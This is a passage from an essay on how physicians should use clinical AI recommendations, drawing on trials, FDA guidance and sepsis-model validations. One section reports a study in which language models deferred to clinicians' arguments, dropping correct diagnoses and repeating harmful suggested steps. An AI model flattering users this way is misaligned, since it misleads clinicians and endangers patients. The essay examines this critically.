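The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with AI while the adjusted odds were lower, possibly because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other.

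Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool is unlikely to have a large benefit but may have a small one. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Failures were rarer than expected, which made a modest effect hard to detect. They found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

Experts also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds that they rated the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the increase for treatment plans was almost the same. Reports that the tool improved diagnosis are based on these ratings. But the experts were judging written records, and a better record doesn't always mean better treatment. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure.

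Part of the explanation may be that the officers did not act on much of the advice. The researchers examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. Experts rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

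This fits an objection to London that Blackman and Veerapen quote. People respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement or a colleague's advice, so a more accurate tool may not make patients healthier. Supporters of proven reliability can accept this, but they then have to test the physician and the tool together.

### Software and patients change

The weakest point in the comparison with drugs is that an AI tool may change after its approval, as Stier objects. Patients and equipment also differ between hospitals. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic's example of a model that detected diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

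They reply that such failures come from the algorithm and its training data, and that good documentation of how developers built the tool would reveal the risk. Explaining a single output would not solve the problem. A tool that keeps giving confident answers while its accuracy slowly falls is more dangerous than the one in the Thai hospital, where the failure was visible. A physician who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice the decline. Regular monitoring by the hospital would be a better safeguard than her vigilance or a list of reasons.

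Trials also take time. The MASAI researchers enrolled their last participant in December 2022 and published the interval-cancer results in 2026. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues say their results should be treated as a benchmark for that time because newer versions will probably perform differently. A hospital may therefore have outcome evidence only for a version it can no longer buy. It can run the new version on old cases and see where its answers differ from the old version's, which is much quicker than a new trial. But similar answers on old cases don't guarantee that physicians will use the new version in the same way.

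### A good policy and a good decision

A tool's average performance can justify installing it in a hospital, but the tool can still give the wrong recommendation for one patient. A drug that does well in trials can also be wrong for one patient, so a supporter of this view can reply that the average is the best guide a physician has until she learns something that sets her patient apart, such as a recent bleed that the tool missed.

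Durán and Jongsma themselves say that reliability justifies believing a result but isn't enough to justify acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One physician gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both are being cautious and both believe the algorithm, but its accuracy cannot settle which of them is right. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a commentary on Durán and Jongsma's paper, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action. They find some of the paper's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

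Proven reliability can give a physician good reason to believe a risk estimate without understanding where it came from. But a recommendation to treat also contains a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and a test of accuracy cannot show that this judgement is right for every patient.

### Most tools have no such trial

The Kenyan trial is among the first anywhere to test whether generative AI improves outcomes for patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If supporters of the view insist on outcome trials, physicians would therefore have to stop using many of the tools they have now. Accepting evidence of accuracy instead would fall short of the standard that makes the comparison with drugs persuasive.

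A middle course is reasonable for some tools. Physicians use many laboratory tests that have had no outcome trial, because the tests accurately identify patients whom a proven treatment helps. The same reasoning could apply to an AI tool that recommends anticoagulants, since many trials have shown that these drugs prevent strokes in patients with atrial fibrillation. Developers would need to show that the tool selects patients like those who benefited in the trials. The reasoning doesn't apply to a tool that recommends treatment for patients whom the trials left out, because nobody has shown that treating them does more good than harm.

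### What Mrs K's physician would need to find out

On this view, Mrs K's physician needs to know what evidence there is that the tool's recommendations are good, but not why it recommended an anticoagulant. She, or more realistically someone at her hospital, should find out whether researchers have validated the current version outside the place where it was developed, and whether that validation included enough people over 80. If the tool predicts strokes and bleeds, she should ask how well calibrated it is in that age group. She should also ask whether anyone has compared patients' outcomes with and without the tool, and whether the hospital still monitors it. Good results from another kind of AI would not help her. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the Kenyan analysis were over 55, and the trial did not test a tool for prescribing anticoagulants.

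The physician then has to check that researchers tested the tool for patients like Mrs K. If they left out people with recent bleeding, its record of accuracy doesn't show how accurate it is for a woman who bled six weeks ago. If they included such people, some of their records were probably incomplete too, and the tool's published error rate already reflects mistakes caused by missing information. Once Mrs K has mentioned the bleed, the physician should still correct the record and run the tool again. If it still recommends an anticoagulant and the evidence covers patients like Mrs K, the physician can rely on its estimate of the risks even if she can't explain how the tool produced it. She would still have to discuss with Mrs K whether to accept those risks and when to start treatment.

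## The view that the recommendation is a second opinion to be weighed

Physicians already handle advice they can't fully check when they ask a colleague for a second opinion and compare it with their own. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask whether a diagnostic AI system could take the colleague's place. They conclude that the system can confirm a physician's diagnosis, but if it contradicts the diagnosis, another human has to help resolve the disagreement.

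On this view, the physician can weigh the recommendation without understanding the system's reasons, but the system's track record alone doesn't decide the case. The difficulty is deciding how much the recommendation should count.

### A rule for agreement and disagreement

A patient may ask for a second opinion because she doubts a diagnosis, or a physician may want a colleague's expertise. Sometimes the rules require one, as in German breast cancer screening. Kempt and Nagel argue that in every case the second physician must take as much care as if she were making the initial diagnosis, so the two opinions deserve equal weight. Philosophers call the two physicians epistemic peers, meaning they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. A peer's disagreement is a reason to be less confident, and the physician in charge needs a justification for dismissing it.

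Peers can resolve a disagreement by exchanging reasons. One might point to a shadow on a scan that the other had overlooked. Kempt and Nagel think this is impossible with an AI system, because it offers no reasons and doesn't respond to the physician's. She could adjust its settings until it gave a result she found sensible, but that result would only reflect her own assumptions. She would have to either adopt a diagnosis she couldn't confirm or reject it without being able to explain why.

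Kempt and Nagel's solution is the "rule of disagreement". The physician makes her own diagnosis and then consults the AI system. She may proceed if it agrees with her, but asks another physician if it contradicts her. Kempt and Nagel compare the system to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it with him. They argue that the physician shouldn't simply adopt his diagnosis, however good his record was, because he can no longer take responsibility for it.

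That seems right, but she would be foolish to ignore his diagnosis. She would probably look at the scan again or order another test. His opinion would still be evidence even though he could no longer defend it.

The rule also has drawbacks, which Kempt and Nagel accept. A system that physicians consult only after making their own diagnosis saves them little time and doesn't help places with too few physicians. Where no physician is available, they think the need for care outweighs their concerns about responsibility. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they warn that physicians may be tempted to look at the system's answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. Software could prevent this by responding only after the physician has entered a diagnosis.

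### Who has to justify what

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule relies too much on agreement between physician and system. The two can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. A physician who treats agreement as confirmation should be able to explain why it confirms the diagnosis, which she can't do without knowing how the system reached its output. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement requires another physician, agreement does too. Using the system would then slow diagnosis, which they think may be a good reason to reject the rule.

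Agreement between a clinician and an AI system can mislead. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss "false confirmation", in which both make the same mistake and their agreement makes the clinician more confident in it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use AI information in complex decisions, some participants became more confident in a plan when the AI's information matched it. A few who had not yet formed a plan adopted the AI's.

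But that doesn't mean every agreement needs another physician. A hospital can use past cases to find out how often a physician and a system are right when they agree, even if nobody knows why they agree. If they are right 99% of the time, calling in a colleague for every agreement would be a poor use of the colleague's time, but it might be sensible if they are right only 80% of the time.

When the physician and the system disagree, the physician can make the final decision but still owes the patient reasons, and her willingness to take the blame isn't one. If the system's diagnosis is plausible, she should be able to give evidence against it, such as a symptom missing from the record. If the system has misread a scan, pointing out the error is enough. But it would be unfair to demand that she refute a calculation nobody can inspect. That demand could also discourage her from diagnosing rare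 diseases, because disagreeing with a usually accurate system would always look like the riskier choice.

### Whether an AI system can be a peer

*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports an argument much like Kempt and Nagel's. Physicians learn to explain their reasoning to one another, which helps them find each other's errors, but an algorithm can't justify its reasoning and so can't be an equal "sparring partner". But some clinicians interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a study of AI for detecting melanoma, compared the AI to a colleague with more expertise, while others compared it to a peer or to someone less expert.

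Another weakness of the comparison with a peer is that the physician and the system rarely have the same evidence. The system may have learned from more cases than any physician will ever see, but the physician can examine the patient and ask questions.

Large language models make the argument about reasons harder to defend, because they do answer questions and respond to objections. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a clinician argues with such a model. The study used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, because several models were tested with different amounts of reasoning before they answered.

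The researchers asked each model to choose a diagnosis and then gave it a clinician's argument for a different one. The argument supported the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, and a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly.

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
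| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

A good colleague would have a high figure in the middle column and a low one in the right column. GPT-4o deferred to the clinician almost every time, so its agreement after a discussion was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 with reasoning usually kept its diagnosis, even a wrong one.

Most of the models switched more often for a correct argument than for a wrong one, which suggests that they respond to reasons at least somewhat. But a physician can't easily tell whether a model changed its answer because of her evidence or because she insisted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 43% of cases when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one and in 74% when the clinician merely asserted it, and a colleague who did this would not be much use as a peer.

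### Treating the output as a test result

One patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* rejected the idea that AI advice is a second opinion. If a doctor uses the technology to recommend an implanted defibrillator, he said, "then that's just data", like a reading from a heart monitor or a blood test.

Kempt and Nagel resist this comparison because second opinions between physicians are more than additional evidence. That describes human second opinions fairly, but Kempt and Nagel have already argued that the AI isn't a peer. They also allow a physician to treat the system's agreement as confirming evidence, so it would be more consistent to treat its disagreement as evidence too.

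*The Deception of Certainty* quotes Grote and Berens, who ask "how much weight should the clinician assign to the algorithm's diagnosis?" Treating the output as a test result also helps answer this question. The weight depends partly on the pre-test probability, or how likely the condition was before the result.

Suppose a tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung, has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. It flags 90% of patients who have an embolism and 15% of patients who don't. Dividing 90 by 15 gives a positive likelihood ratio of 6, so a flag is six times as common in patients with an embolism as in patients without one.

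To use the ratio, the physician turns her pre-test probability into odds, multiplies them by 6 and turns the result back into a probability. A probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 6 gives 2.57, or a probability of 72%. For a negative output, she multiplies the odds by the negative likelihood ratio, which is 10% divided by 85%, or about 0.12.

| Pre-test probability | After a positive output | After a negative output |
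|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 72% | 5% |

The same output can therefore justify different decisions. If the probability of an embolism is 72%, a physician might start treatment while waiting for a scan to confirm the diagnosis. At 24%, the patient probably doesn't have one, but the physician can't safely ignore the possibility.

These figures also show what the rule of disagreement would involve. Suppose physicians have diagnosed something other than an embolism in 2,000 patients, 100 of whom (5%) do have one. The tool flags 90 of those 100 and 285 of the other 1,900. Under the rule, these 375 patients need another physician's opinion, although the original physician was right to rule out an embolism in 285 of them. The tool agrees with the physicians about the remaining 1,625 patients, only 10 of whom have an embolism that both missed.

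So Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can be mistaken, but in this example it is mistaken in fewer than 1% of cases. Sending all 1,625 patients to another physician would be hard to defend. It could be easier to defend if the tool were less accurate or the disease more common. That also depends on how often physicians are right when they disagree with the tool.

Some tools give a probability instead of a yes or no. If a tool reports a 40% risk of embolism, that figure already takes into account how common embolism was among the patients in its training data, so the physician shouldn't treat it as a likelihood ratio or add it to her own estimate.

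### Counting the same facts twice

The calculation works only if the tool adds information the physician hasn't already taken into account. Suppose 5% of the breathless patients who come to an emergency department have an embolism. One breathless patient has a fast pulse and recently had surgery, so his physician raises her estimate to 30%. The tool finds the same two facts in his record and flags him. If she multiplies the odds by 6 because of the flag, she gets 72%, but she has counted both facts twice.

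But suppose the tool flags everyone with a fast pulse and recent surgery. Among these patients, a flag is just as common in those without an embolism as in those with one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability is still 30%. If the physician raises her estimate because of the flag, she counts the pulse and the surgery twice, once in her own estimate and once through the tool.

A tool often uses some facts that the physician has considered and some that she hasn't. Suppose this one also reads a blood test she hasn't seen. Among patients with a fast pulse and recent surgery, it now flags 90% of those with an embolism and 45% of those without. The ratio for this group is 2, so a flag raises the probability of an embolism from 30% to 46%. The published ratio of 6 comes from breathless patients in general and would make her far too confident.

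If she doesn't know the ratio for patients like hers, she can start from the 5% for all breathless patients, use the tool's result to get 24%, and then adjust only for findings the tool didn't have, such as a swollen calf. This estimate is rough, because a simple flag contains less detail than the facts behind it, but it avoids most of the double-counting.

The same reasoning explains why a second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Suppose a physician misses 100 of 1,000 patients with an embolism. A tool with 90% sensitivity whose mistakes are unrelated to hers would catch about 90 of those 100. Another tool with the same sensitivity might miss the same 100 patients she missed, and so catch none of them. A system trained on clinicians' diagnoses may well miss some of the same cases they do.

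### How the physician's question steers the answer

A language model's answer can also lose its independence because of what the physician types. In their main experiment, Lopez and colleagues first gave each model only the description of a case. They then added an expert's notes, which listed sensible next steps and possible diagnoses, including the correct one. In a third version, the notes did not include the correct diagnosis, and they proposed next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. They ran every version 20 times.

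The models borrowed from the notes anyway. They listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses in 65.8% of runs without the notes and 93.5% with them. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. GPT-4o also borrowed from notes that practising clinicians had written about six other cases, and its figure for diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

Expert notes increased how often the models included the correct diagnosis in their lists by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading notes reduced this rate by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

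The average gain is larger than the average loss, but this doesn't mean physicians should share their views with the model. The expert's notes contained the right answer, so a model could improve just by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from copying. A physician who already has the right diagnosis on her list learns little when the model repeats it. If she has missed it, she needs the model to supply it, and sharing her notes makes that less likely.

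The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians judged 246 of the misleading next steps harmful. Of the steps that could cause or hasten a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% in at least one of its 20 runs, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting 11.1%. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 27 such steps, so small differences between models mean little.

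Without notes, GPT-5 with its reasoning turned off included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs, and misleading notes reduced this to 65.1%. When the notes began with a statement that the clinician was not confident in them, this loss disappeared, and expert notes still helped. But no wording the researchers tried reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

The study used simulations with short, polished notes and models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. It didn't measure what physicians did with the answers. The exact percentages will date quickly, but the large differences between models are a good reason not to assume a new one is immune.

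### When to form a view and how to ask

Kempt and Nagel want the physician to make her diagnosis before consulting the system. Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" approach for models that tend to agree with the clinician. She gets the model's list of diagnoses before telling it her own. She can follow both recommendations by writing down her diagnosis, asking the model for its list without revealing hers, and then comparing the two.

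In the interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians wanted to complete their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question that assessment, although others used the recommendation as a starting point. The order in which a physician and a system read a case may affect how a court judges a mistake. Kempt and Nagel suggest that software require the physician to enter a diagnosis before it shows its answer. Such software should withhold her diagnosis from the model until the model has produced its answer.

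The wording of the question matters too. "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" invites agreement. The physician would do better to describe the patient and ask what could explain the symptoms and what would be most dangerous to miss. Even then, she chooses which facts to include. If she already suspects pneumonia, she may leave out the swollen calf that points to a clot, and the model will answer without it. The AI Consult tool in the Kenyan trial had this limitation because it read what the clinical officer had typed. The physician should therefore deliberately include findings that don't fit her diagnosis.

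Once the physician has the model's answer, she can share her own view, say she is unsure of it, and ask for reasons against it. If the model then changes its answer, she should look for a fact or source she can check, because she can learn very little from the change alone.

### When the disagreement is about treatment

A likelihood ratio can't settle a disagreement about treatment, because that also depends on which risks are worth taking.

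Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A well-tested AI tool recommends a full dose of anticoagulant, while an experienced physician prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. Pozzi and colleagues argue that asking another physician could cause a harmful delay and might just produce a third recommendation. The worry about delay isn't very convincing here, because the patient is stable and a phone call to a colleague takes minutes. But the colleague could suggest something else, and she may be no less biased than the physician who called her.

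They suggest finding out what the disagreement is about before trying to resolve it. If the tool lacks a fact that the physician knows, she can add it and run the tool again. If the physician and the tool use the same facts but give the earlier bleeding different weight, a specialist or the published evidence may help. If the question is whether a clot or a bleed would be worse, the physician needs to ask the patient.

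Pozzi and colleagues also mention a compromise, a short course of anticoagulant, as a way to take the tool's advice into account without fully following it. This could be a good choice, but it needs a better justification than lying between the two recommendations, because it might expose the patient to a risk of bleeding without giving enough protection against clots.

### What Mrs K's physician would do with a second opinion

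Mrs K's physician would form her own plan before looking at the tool's recommendation. To do that, she has to ask Mrs K about her recent health, so she learns of the bleed. Suppose she concludes that Mrs K should take an anticoagulant, but only after a specialist has confirmed that the source of the bleeding has healed. The tool recommends starting now.

The physician should add the missing bleed to the record and run the tool again before she consults a colleague, although the rule of disagreement would require consulting one immediately if it applied to treatment as well as diagnosis. If the tool still recommends starting now, a colleague's opinion would be worth having, and Mrs K's case is not too urgent to wait for it.

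Suppose instead that the physician had wanted to start the anticoagulant immediately. The tool's recommendation would have matched her plan, and she might have felt reassured. But the tool had missed the bleed, so the match would have given her no support for starting treatment right away.

If she also consults a language model, she should tell it about Mrs K's bleed, other illnesses and medicines, and ask about the options and their timing before saying which option she prefers. She should also find out where the answers come from. If she, the tool and the model all rely on the same guideline, their agreement adds little to the guideline.

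## Whether the evidence behind the tool applies to this patient

A physician has to know whether what researchers learned about a tool from other patients also holds for her patient, regardless of whether she wants reasons from the tool, proof that it works, or just another opinion. To find out, she needs information about both the tool and the patient.

### The information a physician needs

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance on which software for health professionals the agency regulates as a medical device. Software that analyses scans or heart tracings counts as a device. Software that works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results, can stay outside device regulation if it meets certain conditions. One is that a physician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she relies mainly on her own judgement.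 The FDA recommends that developers give her four kinds of information for this purpose:

- **Intended use:** what the tool is for, who should use it, and for which patients.
- **Inputs:** which facts the tool needs, how to obtain them, why they matter, and how good the data have to be.
- **Development and validation:** a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom developers have not tested the tool or its performance varies widely.
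- **This patient:** the relevant facts about her patient, and what the tool does not know, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

A physician can use all of this without retracing the calculation, although the FDA also thinks it helps to see how the tool's logic applied to the patient. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the treatment guidelines and whether any expected information is missing from the record.

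Another example is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but the FDA would regulate it as a device because physicians could not review its advice independently. They would not know which facts it took from the record, how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. With so little information about the training cases, a physician cannot compare them with her patient.

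Mrs K's tool resembles a third example, in which software reads a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and lists the treatment options in order of priority, but hers recommends a single treatment. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such tools if only one option is clinically appropriate. But Mrs K's physician still has to find out whether starting an anticoagulant now is the only appropriate option. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate.

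The guidance is not binding, and Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how AI products could meet its conditions. If a developer leaves the information out, the software counts as a device and has to meet the rules for devices. The FDA's list therefore describes well what a physician needs, but it does not guarantee that she will get it.

### Advice that leaves no time for review

The FDA holds that physicians cannot independently review advice meant for urgent decisions, because they are unlikely to have enough time. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure, when people cannot adequately consider other information. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, however well its developers document it. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular events from a few familiar measurements,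 but it would if the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

Covington notes that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical. The agency's examples include a tool that uses daily readings to predict whether a person with heart failure will need hospital care, but a physician using it might have a day or more to think.

A physician can study a tool's intended use, required inputs and validation results before her shift, because they are the same for every patient. As the FDA says, nobody can read a validation study while a patient with a suspected stroke is waiting. When the alarm goes off, she should only have to check the facts about the patient. Some of these checks take seconds, such as whether the blood pressure on the screen matches the nurse's latest measurement. For urgent tools, the hospital therefore has to do most of the review in advance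 and teach its staff what to check at the bedside.

### What reaches the physician

A physician may not be able to find this information even when the tool is regulated as a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed the public summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Of these summaries, 47% did not give the study design and 53% did not give the number of participants. Among those that did give the number of participants, the median was 300. Only 24% of all the summaries gave the tool's sensitivity, and only 6% gave the share of positive results that were correct.

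Only 37 of the 691 summaries reported performance separately by age. Among devices cleared in 2021 or later, 19% of the summaries compared performance between groups of patients, up from under 3% for earlier devices.

Clinical trials fill few of these gaps. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the authorised devices to registered trials. Only nine of those trials reported results by subgroup, and four reported them by age. Some trials, particularly in neurology, excluded people aged 75 or over.

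A physician may find details missing from public summaries in the product manual or by asking the developer. Software outside device regulation has no FDA summary. If Mrs K's physician cannot find out whether the validation included people over 80, she cannot count the tool's published accuracy as evidence about an 81-year-old, although the missing information does not show that the tool performs badly for that age group.

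### One patient, many groups

Even with complete documentation, she has to decide which patients Mrs K resembles. *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* quotes the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, who observed that every individual has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The probability of an event can change with the class one chooses, which philosophers call the reference class problem.

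Mrs K is a woman over 80 with atrial fibrillation. She has also bled in the past two months, and the source of the bleeding may have healed. The patients who fit each description have their own rate of serious bleeding on anticoagulants, and all of these rates can be correct.

The more closely a comparison group matches the patient, the fewer people it includes. Suppose a hospital has records of 20,000 people who took anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, but only 12 were women over 80 who had recently bled, like this patient. If two of those 12 bled again, the rate would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 48%. The rate among all 20,000 would be much more precise, but it would not account for her recent bleeding, the most important thing her physician knows about her.

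Prediction models can avoid this problem. They use data from many patients to estimate how much each characteristic matters, then combine the estimates for one person. But their developers must choose which characteristics to include and how to combine them, and these choices can greatly affect an individual's prediction.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) describes five models built with data from the same 6,087 patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein of the leg. All five used the same six facts, including age, sex and a blood test result. Three of them performed equally well on discrimination, each scoring 0.84.

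Those three models estimated one patient's risk of a clot at 2.8%, 1.2% and 1.1%. Physicians commonly use a threshold of 2%, so only the first estimate would have been high enough to justify investigating further. The two models with slightly lower discrimination estimated this patient's risk at 0% and 10%.

This is partly because the model that gave 2.8% put all 6,087 patients above the threshold. Discrimination measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it could not reveal this. But even the other two models, both well calibrated, differed at the 2% threshold, where one detected 98% of the clots and the other only 82%. Yusufujiang and colleagues tested the models on the same patients they had used to build them, so the models may differ even more on other patients.

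A model's predictions can also change if it is built from a different sample of patients. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* describes how to measure this. Researchers build many versions of the model from resampled data and count how often a patient's predicted risk falls on the other side of a treatment threshold from the original prediction. With a large enough dataset, predictions cross the threshold mainly for patients whose risk is very close to it.

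A physician doesn't have to settle which group is the right one if a reasonable change in the estimate wouldn't affect her decision. Another patient in the thrombosis study had estimates ranging from 3% to 37%, a much larger disagreement, but all of them were above 2% and would have led to the same decision.

*Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* argues that a predicted risk of 11% describes people with the same risk factors and is not the patient's own chance of becoming ill. This is a good warning against treating the figure as a measurement of the patient's body. But 11% is still the most sensible figure to use until the physician learns something relevant that the model did not take into account.

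### An average that fits nobody

Calibration can hide the same problem. Suppose a tool predicts a 10% risk of serious bleeding on an anticoagulant for each of 900 patients, and 90 of them bleed, exactly as predicted. But a third of the patients have advanced kidney disease, which the tool doesn't account for.

| | Patients | Risk of serious bleeding | Patients who bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advanced kidney disease | 600 | 4% | 24 |
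| With advanced kidney disease | 300 | 22% | 66 |
| All | 900 | 10% | 90 |

The average risk among the 900 patients is 10%, but 600 have a risk of 4% and 300 have a risk of 22%. If physicians followed the tool and withheld the drug above a risk of 15%, they would give it to all 900, including the 300 at high risk. If their limit were 8%, they would withhold it from everyone, including the 600 at low risk. A check of the tool's overall calibration would not reveal either mistake.

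A hospital could find the problem by comparing predicted and observed bleeding separately in people with and without kidney disease. It would need enough patients in each group, and someone would have to think of checking for kidney disease. Researchers often compare groups by age, sex and ethnicity, but a different characteristic may matter for a particular drug.

The comparison also depends on the records. Suppose the hospital compared patients who had bled recently with those who had not, but the letters about many bleeds had gone missing, as Mrs K's did. The hospital would then count some patients who had bled among those who had not, and the difference between the two groups would look smaller than it is. A physician who asks about bleeding can put her own patient in the right group even if the letter is missing.

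### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

A tool that performs well for the patients its developers studied can still perform badly for others. A hospital may treat sicker patients than those in the original study. A disease may become rarer or its treatment may improve, so the same facts about a patient imply a different risk. Staff may also record those facts differently. Researchers call such changes dataset shift.

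The best-documented example is a sepsis prediction model that Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the ROC curve of only 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported.

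Abulibdeh and colleagues recount that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. So for every 1,000 stays, roughly 70 patients had sepsis and the model flagged 180, but only about 23 of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Epic and the researchers were partly measuring different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone and timed its onset differently. Hospitals bill for sepsis after it has been diagnosed, but physicians want a warning before then. Physicians therefore need to know exactly what a tool predicts, as well as how accurately it does so.

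The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Across published tests, its discrimination ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

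These results describe the original model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it beforehand.

| Health system | Discrimination | Score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of a blood count |
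|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original everywhere. For the same patients, the original's discrimination was between 0.65 and 0.84. It would therefore be wrong to judge a hospital that has updated its software by the 67% figure. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, so a physician should find out which version she has.

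At these thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems, so a physician who changed hospitals could easily misread the score. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients.

Epic advises against relying on scores from its sepsis model in the first hour of a visit if the patient has not yet had a complete blood count. The study therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without having had one. In Michigan, this removed about 30 of every 100 patients with sepsis. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70, or 42 of the original 100. Staff may have recognised many of the others without its help, but a physician should not take the absence of an alert as evidence that a newly arrived patient is well.

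### Results from the wrong part of the hospital

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The model ran in the background, and clinicians did not see its scores. Its discrimination was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

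The overall figure is higher because 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. The model can fairly easily give someone with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with a high fever and low blood pressure. A ward physician has the harder task of working out which of her sick patients is developing sepsis, and the overall figure is a poor measure of how well the model does that.

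Dutta and colleagues also tested predictions of sepsis within the next eight hours. Discrimination was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. For whole visits, it was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis was used. If a physician in intensive care is told that the model scores 0.94, the figure is accurate but does not apply to her patients.

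The model's scores run from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9, and about 11% of the patients flagged at that threshold had sepsis.

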